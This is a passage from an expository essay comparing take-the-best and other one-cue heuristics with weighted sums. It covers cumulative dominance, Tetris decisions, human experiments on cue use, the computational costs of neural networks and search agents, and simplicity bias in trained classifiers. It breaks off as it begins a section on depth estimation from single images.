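Agreement in 96% of comparisons could mean that the first cue often outweighs strong contrary evidence from the other cues, or that such evidence is rare. Dominance explains much of the agreement. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one cue and worse on none. Every rule that counts the cues in the right direction picks the dominant option, whether it tallies the cues, weights them or stops at the first difference. In Şimşek's data, one option dominated the other or the two tied on every cue in an average of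 51% of pairs with yes/no attributes and 25% of pairs with numerical ones.

Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition than ordinary dominance and therefore more common. Checking for it requires knowing the order of the weights, but not their sizes. One option cumulatively dominates another if, as the cue values are added up from the most important cue to the least, its running total is never behind and is ahead at least once. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, give the example of two options with the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Neither dominates in the ordinary sense, but the first option has the more important cue and cumulatively dominates, because its running totals are 1, 1, 2 and the second's are 0, 1, 2.

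Şimşek illustrates the relation with two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins. The second has three, five and one. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first has more coins at each step of a running count that starts with the most valuable, with 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9. One can therefore pair each coin in the second pile with a different coin of at least the same value in the first, so the first pile must be worth more. This holds for any coin values that keep the same order.

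Rearranging the weighted sum shows why. With three cues, and dᵢ again as the difference between the options on cue i,

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

If the weights are positive and decreasing, the bracketed terms on the right that contain weights are all positive. The other factors are one option's leads in the running totals. If none of those leads is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive for any such weights.

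Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, worked through every case with three yes/no cues. These cues give eight possible profiles and 28 pairs of different profiles. Simple dominance settles 19 of the pairs. In eight of the other nine, one option cumulatively dominates, so any decreasing weights give the same answer as take-the-best. The answer depends on the sizes of the weights only when one option has just the first cue and the other has just the second and third. Take-the-best therefore disagrees with a compensatory weighted sum on at most one pair in 28. Tallying never contradicts the compensatory sum, but it ties on six pairs, where the choice is a guess, so its expected score is 25 out of 28.

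The comparison of Cities A and B is the four-cue version of that one awkward pair. A's lead in the running totals is 1, 0, −1, −2, so neither city cumulatively dominates, and which one has the higher weighted sum depends on the weights. If B had only one of its three cues, A would never fall behind, so every decreasing set of weights would favour A.

Baucells Alibés and colleagues calculated how often simple and cumulative dominance would occur if cue values were random. They found that with many cues, simple dominance becomes too rare to explain why one-cue-at-a-time rules do well, while cumulative dominance stays reasonably common.

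In Şimşek's yes/no data, cumulative dominance or a tie covered an average of 87% of pairs, and the first cue agreed with the weighted sum in an average of 93%. The high rate of agreement thus comes mostly from pairs in which the lesser cues could not overrule the first. In the other 13%, the order of the weights could not settle the decision, and the averages imply that the first cue agreed with the sum only about half the time.

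### Dominance in Tetris

A person or network that makes many choices in a row may also face mostly easy comparisons. In *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, Şimşek and colleagues (2016) looked for the same relations in the game, where a player rotates and drops falling pieces to complete rows on a grid. Tetris programs usually score every possible placement of a piece with a weighted sum and pick the placement with the highest score.

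*The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) describes one such sum, which Pierre Dellacherie tuned by trial and error. It subtracts four points for each hole left in the stack and one point for each unit of four other features, such as the height at which the piece lands. It adds one point for each unit of a feature that rewards clearing rows. The formula cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. Its weights are compensatory because the other five features have a combined weight of five, against four for holes. The features are also counts, so a large difference on just one of the five can outweigh a hole.

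The exact weights matter less than one would expect. The median number of possible placements is 17. When the researchers removed every placement that another one dominated, the median fell to 3, and when they used cumulative dominance, it fell to 1. So in at least half of the decisions, someone who knew only which features were good or bad, and their order of importance, could have identified the best placement.

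"Easy" here means that one can choose well without knowing the weights. Haile and Sibert (2025), in *Decisions in Tetris are Often Hard*, instead use the ratings of a model that plays at a high human level. They call a decision easy if the model rates one placement clearly above the rest, and harder the more plausible placements there are. The same decision can be easy by the first standard and hard by the second. For example, if two placements are identical except that one leaves the stack one unit lower, the lower one dominates, even though a good player would rate the two almost equally.

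The Tetris result also applies only to the features that people designed for the game. A placement that dominates another on the number of holes may not dominate it on the raw squares of the grid. A deep network that learned its own features might face many more conflicts at its input than at its last layer, or the reverse.

### A one-cue rule that looks like a weighted average

Conversely, a rule that uses one cue at a time can produce choices that look like trade-offs. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) simulated such a rule in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*. The rule picks one attribute at random, with a probability equal to that attribute's share of the total weight, and chooses the option that is better on it.

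Suppose two job candidates differ on three attributes with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The rule decides by the first attribute half the time, by the second a third of the time and by the third a sixth of the time. Each decision ignores two attributes, but over many decisions every attribute influences the choices in proportion to its weight. If candidate A is better on the first attribute and B on the other two, the rule picks each of them half the time, as if the two lesser attributes together exactly balanced the first.

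Atun and colleagues ran this rule and a weighted average with some random noise on the same 8,100 pairs of candidates with ratings from 1 to 9. They then estimated from the choices how much weight each simulated decision-maker gave to each attribute, as a researcher would with real participants. The estimated weights were nearly the same for the two rules.

Accuracy offers one way to separate them. The random one-attribute rule picked the candidate with the higher weighted average in only 73% of pairs with three attributes, and 67% with five. But it reaches 83% with three attributes if it requires a lead of at least three points on the chosen attribute and otherwise draws another. This modified rule still uses one attribute for the final decision, and the estimated weights still look compensatory. When Atun and colleagues applied a standard test that sorts people into users of take-the-best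 and users of a weighted average, it classified the modified rule's choices as a weighted average in 85% of the three-attribute simulations.

Response times can tell the rules apart. Consider two pairs of candidates:

| Attribute (weight) | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (3) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second (2) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Third (1) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

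In both pairs, A's weighted average is a third of a point higher than B's, so someone who computes the average should take equally long over each. Someone who uses one attribute at a time should be faster with the first pair, because any attribute they pick shows a large difference. In the simulations, the random one-attribute rule took less time when the attributes disagreed more sharply (a correlation of −0.18), while the time the weighted average took was almost unrelated to the disagreement (0.01).

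Atun and colleagues then gave 54 people in Paris 450 such choices each, with a time limit of three to five seconds. The participants picked the better candidate 84% of the time, typically in about a second and a half. When take-the-best and the weighted average recommended different candidates, between 63% and 69% of participants mostly followed the average, depending on the number of attributes. Some of them were too accurate for any version of the one-attribute rule to explain. Among the rest, the average correlation between disagreement and response time was between −0.02 and 0.05, which fits the weighted average. A second experiment with 63 people also found no sign of the negative correlation that the one-attribute rule predicts.

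An earlier experiment by the psychologists Bergert and Nosofsky had supported the opposite conclusion. Their participants judged which insects were more poisonous, and a random one-cue rule explained both choices and response times better than a weighted sum did. Atun and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Bergert and Nosofsky's participants had to learn the importance of each cue from feedback. In the training examples, the best cue and the weighted sum always agreed, so participants could do well by learning a single cue and saw no conflict that might have taught them otherwise. In the experiment with job candidates, the weights were displayed, so nobody had to learn them.

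### What choices can show about process

Choices are good evidence against a rule. For example, a person or network that reliably picks City B over City A is not using take-the-best with the cues in that order. But a test set of ordinary cases will contain few pairs in which the best cue favors one option and several other cues favor the other. Şimşek's results suggest that a one-cue rule and a weighted sum could each match well above 90% of the same choices.

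A choice of City A is weaker evidence, because a weighted sum with steep weights would also choose it. Dummel (2016) argues in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making* that psychologists have often overlooked this. Two leading accounts of human choice assume that people who consistently follow the most valid cue ignore the others. On one account, people have several strategies, and these people are using take-the-best. On the other, everyone adds up evidence cue by cue until it passes a threshold, and these people have a threshold so low that the first cue is enough. However, experiments by Dummel, Jan Rummel and Andreas Voss found signs that people who choose in line with take-the-best still take in the additional information.

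The participants in Paris who mostly followed take-the-best behaved similarly. They took longer to decide and were less confident when the lesser attributes favoured the other candidate. A weaker lead on the best attribute in those cases could have explained part of this, but the effect remained when Atun and colleagues controlled for the size of the lead. Most of these choices were noncompensatory, but evidence that take-the-best would never have looked up still affected the decision process. These participants were also not significantly faster than those who followed the weighted average, although we would expect them to be if they had stopped after one attribute.

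Response times are of little use with a standard neural network, because the forward pass takes the same number of steps for easy and hard pairs. But an experimenter can read the network's scores as well as its choices. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, City A, which has only the first cue, outscores City B, which has the other three, by 0.125. City A would outscore a city with none of the cues by 1. The network chooses City A in both cases, but the difference in margin shows that the lesser cues went into the total.

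The margin can even affect the choices themselves. Many language models draw an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. Under the usual formula for two options, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), where the margin is A's score minus B's. A margin of 1 gives A a probability of 73%, and a margin of 0.125 gives it 53%. The Martignon–Hoffrage theorem covers only systems that pick the higher score every time. In a system that samples, lesser cues will affect the choices even if the weights are strictly noncompensatory. This makes it harder to infer a language model's attribute weights from how often it chooses each option.

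In a single-layer network, one can check directly whether each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. In a deep network, a cue's effect passes through many layers and can depend on the other cues, so researchers have to intervene. They can keep the best cue fixed, change the lesser ones, and record both the scores and the choice. If the scores stay the same, the lesser cues have no influence on that comparison. If the scores change but the choice never does, the network uses the lesser cues, but they don't overrule the best one. Take-the-best and a steeply weighted sum make the same choices in this test, so researchers need the scores to tell them apart.

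## What frugality saves: information, steps, time or computation

Take-the-best and a steeply weighted sum can make the same choices, but they take different amounts of work. A rule can save look-ups, reasoning steps, elapsed time or total computation, and saving one doesn't guarantee saving the others.

### Counting elementary steps

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) measures the effort of using a decision rule on a given problem as the number of elementary steps a person needs to reach a choice. These steps include reading a value, comparing two values, adding and multiplying.

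The following counts are for a person who knows the cue validities by heart and compares City A, which has only the most valid of four cues, with City B, which has the other three.

| Rule | Values read | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tallying | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Weighted additive rule | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 24 |

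Take-the-best saves effort partly by skipping cues and partly by avoiding arithmetic. If the cities were equal on the first three cues, a person using it would read all eight values, make four comparisons and then choose, for a total of 13 steps. That requires as much information as tallying or the weighted additive rule, but no arithmetic. However, someone who has to find the best cue from a list of validities needs four more readings and three more comparisons, so the choice between A and B takes 11 steps instead of 4.

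A simple count of steps treats multiplying as no harder than looking at a cue. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained people to use six rules, one per session, and had them make twenty decisions with each. In a typical problem, participants chose among two to six job candidates rated on two to four attributes. A count that weighted each kind of step differently was a good predictor of both how long participants took and how much effort they reported.

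Saving steps matters most when time is short. In computer simulations, Payne and colleagues found that some heuristics were nearly as accurate as the full weighted calculation with far fewer steps, although no single heuristic did well in every setting. Under a time limit, several heuristics were more accurate than the full calculation, possibly because a person using a rule with fewer steps gets further through it before time runs out.

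### Combining all the cues at once

Adding up steps gives the time a decision takes only if the steps happen one after another. Suppose instead that steps can happen together when they don't depend on each other. The weighted additive rule then takes six rounds for the two cities: one to read all eight values, one to multiply, two to add in pairs, one to compare the totals and one to choose. Take-the-best takes three rounds if the cities differ on the first cue, because both cities' values can be read together. Each further cue adds two rounds, so it takes nine if they differ only on the fourth. The weighted additive rule can therefore finish sooner, even though it involves more steps in total.

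If people can combine cues in parallel, they have less reason to skip any. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, argue that people combine cues this way automatically. Their parallel constraint satisfaction model is a small network with a node for each cue and each option. A cue has a positive link to an option it favours and a negative link to one it counts against. The options have a negative link to each other because the person can choose only one. One extra node has a constant activation of 1 and activates each cue through a link whose strength reflects the cue's validity.

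All the other nodes start at zero. In every round, the input to node i is a weighted sum of the activations a of the nodes linked to it:

inputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ

The node's next activation is then

aᵢ(1 − decay) + inputᵢ(1 − aᵢ) if the input is zero or positive

aᵢ(1 − decay) + inputᵢ(aᵢ + 1) if the input is negative

The decay is usually 0.05, and the terms in brackets after the input keep activations between −1 and 1. The rounds continue until the activations stop changing, and the model chooses the option with the highest activation.

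Links work in both directions, unlike those in a standard forward pass. As one city gains activation, the cues in its favour gain activation too, and the cues against it lose some. The model therefore predicts that people's opinions of the cues will shift as they decide. Glöckner, Betsch and a third psychologist asked people to rate the validity of several cues before and after thinking about a pair of cities, and found that the ratings shifted in this way.

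The model also predicts that conflict between cues slows people down. In a series of experiments on city sizes, participants saw three or six cues in an open table and were told to decide well but quickly. Most participants' choices matched those of a weighted sum of all the cues, and even with six cues the median decision took less than three seconds. They took longer when the cues conflicted, even among pairs where take-the-best would have stopped at the same cue.

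Other experiments that showed people all the cues had similar results. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes one in which Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher (2018) had people choose quickly between job candidates with three to five attributes. A weighted sum best fitted the choices of 59% of participants, and take-the-best fitted those of 29%. The people who weighted the attributes were more accurate and no slower. Atun and colleagues also had people judge job candidates, and found little sign that using one attribute saved time.

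Forst and Glöckner tested whether people switch to step-by-step rules when they think carefully (*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, 2026). They gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, with predictions from four experts of known accuracy. They told half the participants to decide intuitively and the other half to take their time. The deliberate group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice and picked the better stock in 91% of cases, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group. But the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. Across both groups, the parallel model best accounted for 59% of participants, the weighted additive rule for 28%, and simpler heuristics for 13%.

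Choices alone would not have supported this classification, because take-the-best matched 87% of them and the best-fitting version of the parallel model matched 93%. Forst and Glöckner also used decision times and confidence ratings. The main evidence against a step-by-step weighted sum was that people decided faster when the experts agreed, even though the number of predictions was always the same.

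People can fit the parallel model even if they rarely let weaker cues overrule better ones. Its parameter P controls how strongly the best cues dominate. Each cue's weight is its validity minus 0.5, the chance level, raised to the power P. For validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a P of 1 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last three together outweigh the first. A P of 2 gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each is larger than the sum of those after it, so a weighted sum would make the same choices as take-the-best. In Forst and Glöckner's experiment, the average fitted P was 1.70 in the intuitive group and 1.97 in the deliberate group. Many participants may therefore have taken in all four predictions but seldom let the weaker experts overrule the best one.

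In *Modeling Compensatory and Non-Compensatory Cue Use as Continuous Differences in Subjective Weighting of Cues*, Forst and Bröder reanalysed 94,792 decisions by 688 people. People whom earlier methods had classed as users of one-cue heuristics had higher values of P, which correspond to steeper cue weights. Forst and Bröder conclude that relying on one cue could be an extreme form of weighting within a single parallel process. However, someone who actually stopped at the first cue would also tend to get a high P, because the model needs steep weights to reproduce that person's choices.

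### How many cues can people take in at a glance?

Most of the experiments in which people combined cues with little effort used few cues. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies in which participants could see all the information, and found that the share using a one-cue or similar strategy ranged from 0% to 81%. For example, when airport customs officers judged from written profiles which passengers to search, take-the-best described the decisions of almost two thirds of the officers better than a compensatory rule did.

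Pachur suggests that a limit on visual attention is part of the explanation. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are up to about four, but beyond that they have to count. In two experiments, participants judged which of two diamonds was more valuable from either four or eight attributes. More of them used a one-cue strategy with eight attributes than with four. Those who tried to combine eight attributes were slow and made many mistakes in applying their rule. It made no difference whether the display used the same symbols for every attribute or different ones.

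The parallel account therefore weakens the case for skipping cues when a few are in plain view, but not in general. The limit seems to be specific to human vision. A network layer with eight inputs needs twice as many multiplications as one with four, but it doesn't have to switch to a slower method.

### Paying for information or recalling it

Combining cues can be easy even when getting them is expensive. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review experiments with a stock-market game in which participants choose between companies and pay to uncover each cue. When information was expensive, about 65% of participants chose in line with take-the-best. That share would probably have been somewhat lower if participants had been free to buy the cues in any order, instead of only in order of validity.

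Many people also buy more information than they need. In another experiment with the game, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless cue. Bröder and Newell suspect that people feel safer with all the information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

A high price might put people off whether or not the information is worth it. To rule this out, Bröder and colleagues kept the price constant and varied how much the extra cues improved participants' earnings. Across 11 conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its expected payoff relative to that of a weighted sum (a correlation of 0.83). But most participants who had got used to one strategy stuck to it after the payoffs changed.

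Information can also take effort to recall. Bröder and Schiffer had people memorise details about ten suspects in an invented murder case, such as their clothes, and then judge from memory which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. According to Pachur, 44% of participants used take-the-best when they had to recall the details, compared with 20% when the details were on the screen. In another of Bröder and Schiffer's experiments from 2003, 72% of participants who had to keep other material in mind at the same time used take-the-best, compared with 56% of those who did not.

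The extra mental load had the opposite effect in the stock-market game, where the cues were on the screen. Take-the-best earned slightly more than a weighted sum, and 60% of participants without a second task used it. Among those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits, only 26% used it, and most of the rest used compensatory strategies. If weighing cues were hard work, the load should have pushed people towards take-the-best. Bröder and Newell conclude that the hard part was working out which strategy earned the most. In the murder case, participants had to recall each further cue from memory, and the load made recall harder.

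Response times in the murder experiments support the idea that some people stopped searching once a cue distinguished the suspects. Participants whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when they had to recall more cues to reach that point. The number of cues explained more of the delay than the similarity of the suspects did. When people have to retrieve cues one by one, take-the-best can describe both what they choose and how they choose it.

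### Fast or frugal

Under time pressure, people often use fewer cues. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (2024) found that the model that best described people's decisions used four features without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. This does not mean a rule with fewer cues is always faster.

Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, told people which rule to use and measured how well they followed it. Participants saw seven economic indicators for two countries, with coloured ticks and crosses showing which country was ahead on each. The indicators appeared in a different order each time. One group had to tally the ticks, while the other had to use take-the-best, which meant finding the most important indicator on which the countries differed.

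Tallying was faster than take-the-best, although it used more information. When participants had only two seconds to answer, those using take-the-best made many more mistakes than before, while those tallying did about as well. Take-the-best was also harder to learn. Of the 99 people told to use it, 26 failed to meet the accuracy and timing requirements for inclusion, compared with one of the 107 told to tally.

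A second experiment listed the indicators in order of importance and replaced the ticks and crosses with pairs of adjectives, such as "better" and "worse". Take-the-best was now faster and held up better under the time limit. The experiment made both changes at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. But the reversal shows that using less information saves time only if the person can find the right cue easily.

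The participants in these experiments had instructions to use a particular rule, so their behaviour is little evidence of which rule people would choose for themselves. It does show why one should measure speed separately from the number of cues used. A person using take-the-best may have to look past six indicators to find the one they need, and the usual count of cues doesn't include this search.

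### What a forward pass costs

A standard neural network doesn't search for cues, because it receives all its inputs together in fixed positions. It also saves no computation on easy cases, because its forward pass takes as many steps for them as for hard ones. The computation increases only when the input is larger, such as a longer text for a language model.

Graphics processors perform thousands of these multiplications at once, so an extra input may add almost nothing to the elapsed time. It still adds to the total computation and energy use. The standard network is therefore much like the parallel version of the weighted additive rule, which takes few rounds but many steps.

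Engineers have developed several ways to avoid part of this computation. They call the approach conditional computation when the part avoided depends on the input. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. A component called the router computes a score for each expert from the layer's input x and selects the experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

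y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and uses four, it avoids fifteen sixteenths of the computation that all of them would need.

A mixture of experts saves computation, but it doesn't reduce the information used or the number of parameters stored. The skipped experts are sets of weights, not cues. The router's scores and the output of every selected expert depend on the whole of x, so the layer can give each of a thousand features some influence on the choice while using a small fraction of its parameters. It must still store all 64 experts, because the router may select the others for another input.

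Early exit (stopping at an intermediate layer) also saves computation but does not reduce the number of cues used. A common method is to attach small output layers at several points in the network and stop at the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If half the pictures exit a 24-layer network after layer 8 and the rest go through all 24, the average is 16 layers, a saving of a third.

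Early exit also stops for a different reason than take-the-best does. A person using take-the-best stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, whether or not lower-ranked cues agree with it. A network can become confident sooner, and so exit earlier, when many cues agree. In this respect early exit is closer to the parallel constraint satisfaction model, which settles faster when the evidence is consistent.

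A third method exploits sparse activation, meaning that many neurons output zero for a given input. A program can skip the multiplications in the next layer that involve those zeros. In the small network described earlier, one hidden neuron outputs zero for City A, so its contribution to the score needs no multiplication. But computing that zero requires adding up the three lesser cues, so the network still needs their values even though they don't affect the score.

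Engineers can also remove weights permanently. Four of the eight hidden-layer weights in the small network are zero. Removing them reduces the multiplications for a pair of cities from 20 to 12, but the network still needs every cue, because each cue is still connected to one of the hidden neurons. The network would become frugal in information only if it lost every connection from some cue. It could then leave that cue out, but it would do so for every pair of cities, not just for those where the choice can already be made from a better cue.

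Some language models restrict which inputs a calculation can use. In one common design, the calculation for each word in a layer directly uses only a window of nearby words. But information can pass from one window to the next over several layers, so a distant word may still affect the answer.

### The cost of learning a cue order

So far, the comparison has favoured take-the-best by leaving out the effort of working out the order of the cues from data. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, discuss a calculation by other psychologists that ordering the cues for the German cities requires 30,627 comparisons, one for each of nine cues on each of the 3,403 pairs of cities (83 × 82 / 2). Critics have argued that take-the-best is simple only because this work happens beforehand.

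Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that people can learn a cue order from others or from very few examples. Ten cities form only 45 pairs, so nine cues would require 405 comparisons. In simulations with 19 sets of data, a version of take-the-best that used exact numerical cue values reached 74% accuracy after learning from seven objects, close to the 76% it reached after learning from half of all the objects. The order it learned from such small samples was often wrong, but it mattered more whether it had learned the direction of each cue, such as whether a city with a university is more likely to be large or small.

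A network also needs computation in advance, to train it. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons learns the German city task from all nine cues. It needs 20 multiplications to score one city and 40 to score a pair. Calculating the weight changes takes roughly twice as much work as scoring the pair, so one training step on one pair needs about 120 multiplications. A hundred passes through the 3,403 pairs would need about 41 million, more than a thousand times the number of comparisons needed to order the cues. A multiplication and a comparison are not equal amounts of work, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.

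The computation needed to train a network or find a cue order can become small per decision if someone uses the result often enough. A company that trains a network once and runs it a billion times spreads the training computation over a billion decisions. People who download a trained network avoid most of this work, as do people who learn a cue order from a parent or a textbook. A fair comparison should count both the network's training and the work of finding the cue order for take-the-best, or neither. But each network decision requires a full forward pass, while a decision with take-the-best may require only looking up two values and comparing them.

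### Networks that buy their cues

A network can also face the same problem as the players of the stock-market game. In medical diagnosis, for instance, each test costs money, and a doctor may not want to order all of them. Engineers can train a network to choose the tests one at a time. Its input is the results so far and a marker for each test that shows whether its result is known. Its output is either one of the remaining tests to order or a diagnosis. Training penalises the network for the price of each test it orders and for a wrong diagnosis, and adjusts the weights to keep the total penalty low.

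A system like this learns both a search rule and a stopping rule. It does save information, because the tests it does not order never enter the computation. But it needs more computation per cue than an ordinary network. If it orders three tests, it runs a forward pass before each order and another to give the diagnosis, four in all, whereas an ordinary network with all the results would run once.

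Learning to buy few cues does not require learning to exclude trade-offs between cues. The four cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 show why. Suppose that each city is equally likely to be the larger before any cue is known, that every cue distinguishes between the two cities, and that the cues provide independent evidence. We can then calculate how accurate different policies would be.

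| Policy | Accuracy | Average number of cues bought |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the first cue and follow it | 90% | 1 |
| Buy all four and weigh them | 91.2% | 4 |
| Keep buying only while the remaining cues could change the choice | 91.2% | 2.37 |

The last policy is as accurate as weighing all the cues but looks up fewer of them. If the first two cues favour A, the odds for A are 36 to 1, which the last two cues cannot overturn, so the policy stops. If the first cue favours A and the second favours B, it looks up the third, and if that also favours B, it looks up the fourth. The policy saves information but is still compensatory, because it decides by the combined odds and weaker cues can together outweigh the best one.

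The policy is 1.2 percentage points more accurate than following the first cue, but it buys an average of 1.37 more cues. If a right answer is worth a dollar more than a wrong one, the extra cues are worth buying only when each costs less than about 0.9 cents. At higher prices, the best policy in this example is to buy one cue and follow it, as take-the-best does. A network that had learned to do this might still be able to weigh all four cues if it got them for free.

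A policy based only on the benefit of the next purchase would stop too early when cues are cheap. After the first cue favours A by 9 to 1, the second cue can reduce the odds only to 9 to 4, so buying it alone never changes the choice. It has value only because the third and fourth cues, if also bought, might change the choice.

### Language models that search and decide when to stop

Some language models work as agents, which can take actions such as searching the web as well as produce text. To search, the model writes a query, and a separate program runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer input and produces either another query or an answer. Earlier results stay in the input unless the program removes or summarises them.

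Such an agent takes in all the text it has collected in each forward pass, as an ordinary network does, but between passes it can leave a page unread, as a person using take-the-best can leave a cue unread. Each page it reads increases the computation needed in later passes, because the model has more text to process.

Language models differ from people in how much extra work recall takes. Bröder and Schiffer's participants used fewer cues when they had to recall them. A language model stores what it learned in its weights, and a forward pass uses those weights whether or not the answer depends on them. The model may therefore recall a fact without extra computation, whereas looking one up requires more passes. An agent that answers without searching uses less outside information, but it may still combine many facts from its training.

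The point at which an agent stops searching is evidence about the policy it has learned only if the agent was free to continue. The program that runs the agent may limit the number of searches, or the user may ask for a certain number of sources. In those cases, the number of pages the agent reads reflects a decision by people.

The number of searches also does not show whether the agent stopped at a good point. An agent stops too early if more reading would have improved its answers enough to justify the extra reading. An experimenter can check for this by making the agent carry on after it is ready to answer and seeing how often its answers improve. An agent searches too long if its later reading was not worthwhile, which the experimenter can check by cutting off the last few searches and seeing how often the answers get worse. Both checks need many questions, because an agent may reasonably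 run a search that turns out to be useless. Paying for a cue that could never help, as some of Bröder and Newell's participants did, is a different kind of mistake because it is never reasonable.

Even an agent that stops after the first useful source may not be using take-the-best. It might be adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold, as in the threshold account of human choice, and one good source might be enough to reach it.

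An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by giving the agent a reliable source that favours one answer and several weaker, independent sources that together favour another. If the agent reads the reliable source first and stops, its behaviour fits both explanations. The experimenter can then add the weaker sources to its input and ask again. If the agent changes its answer, it searched frugally but decided with a compensatory rule. If it keeps its answer, it may be using a noncompensatory rule, or it may weight the first source too heavily for these weaker ones to outweigh it. Adding more weak sources, or making them more reliable, would help to distinguish these two cases.

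## How many input cues trained classifiers and control policies depend on

A standard neural network takes in all its inputs, but its choices may depend on only a few of them. Researchers test this by changing a trained network's inputs and observing the output. These experiments can answer three different questions, and the pair of cities from earlier shows how much the answers can differ. City A has only the first cue, City B has the other three, and the weighted additive rule picks B by 2.1 to 0.9.

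| Question | Test | Answer for the two cities |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the rule process? | Read its design | All four cues |
| Which inputs can change the choice? | Alter some inputs and keep the rest | No single cue, but any two of B's cues together |
| Which inputs suffice for the choice? | Keep some inputs and blank out the rest | Any one of B's three cues |

If all the other cues are blank, B's weakest cue still puts B ahead by 0.6 to 0. A sufficiency test would therefore show that one cue is enough, even though the rule weighed all four. The same test would show that A's only cue is enough for choosing A, although the other cues outweigh it when present. To show that a network ignores some inputs, an experimenter has to change those inputs and hold the others fixed.

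The number of cues also depends on whether we count them for one decision or across many. Take-the-best decides each pair of German cities on one cue, but across all the pairs it may use every cue.

A network is frugal if it depends on few cues, whether or not those cues are good ones. A network that relies on a single misleading cue is therefore still frugal with information.

### One simple feature among hundreds

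In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which they knew every useful feature. In one dataset, each example has 50 features and belongs to one of two classes. The first feature is simple, because a single cut-off at zero separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 features is enough to classify every example correctly.

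To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. This kept the feature's usual range but removed its relation to the class. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was randomized. With all the complex features randomized at once, the networks classified as well as before, and their scores stayed essentially the same. The result held for several kinds of network, and with 249 complex features to one simple one.

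The networks could have learned the complex features. New networks trained on the same number of examples, with the simple feature removed, reached 100% accuracy. The original networks were therefore frugal in the features they used, and no number of complex features could outweigh the simple one.

The networks were not frugal in their inputs, because the researchers had rotated the data before training. Rotation mixes the features, so each number the network receives contains a little of every feature. To recover the simple feature, a network has to add up the 50 numbers with the right weights.

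In another dataset, the simple feature was close to zero for both classes in a tenth of the examples, so that feature alone could classify at most 95% of examples correctly. Each complex feature still allowed 100% accuracy. The networks again used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They would have made no mistakes if, like take-the-best, they had turned to another feature whenever the simple one was near zero.

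Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. These pictures are still artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies relied on artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

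More recent work suggests that the preference for simple features depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to a program that compresses its training data. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex feature takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Recording the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex feature gives a shorter total description after about 3,100 examples.

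Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this account predicts. The account also fits Shah and colleagues' main result, because a shortcut that is never wrong leaves no errors to record, so no amount of data favours the complex features. A network that relies on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong might stop doing so if it were trained on more data.

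### Judging distance from one picture

Networks that estimate distance from a single photograph can choose between two familiar cues. A car that is farther away looks smaller, and its wheels touch the road at a higher point in the picture, closer to the horizon. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, give a formula for each:

distance = f × H / h (from apparent size)

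distance = f × Y / y (from vertical position)

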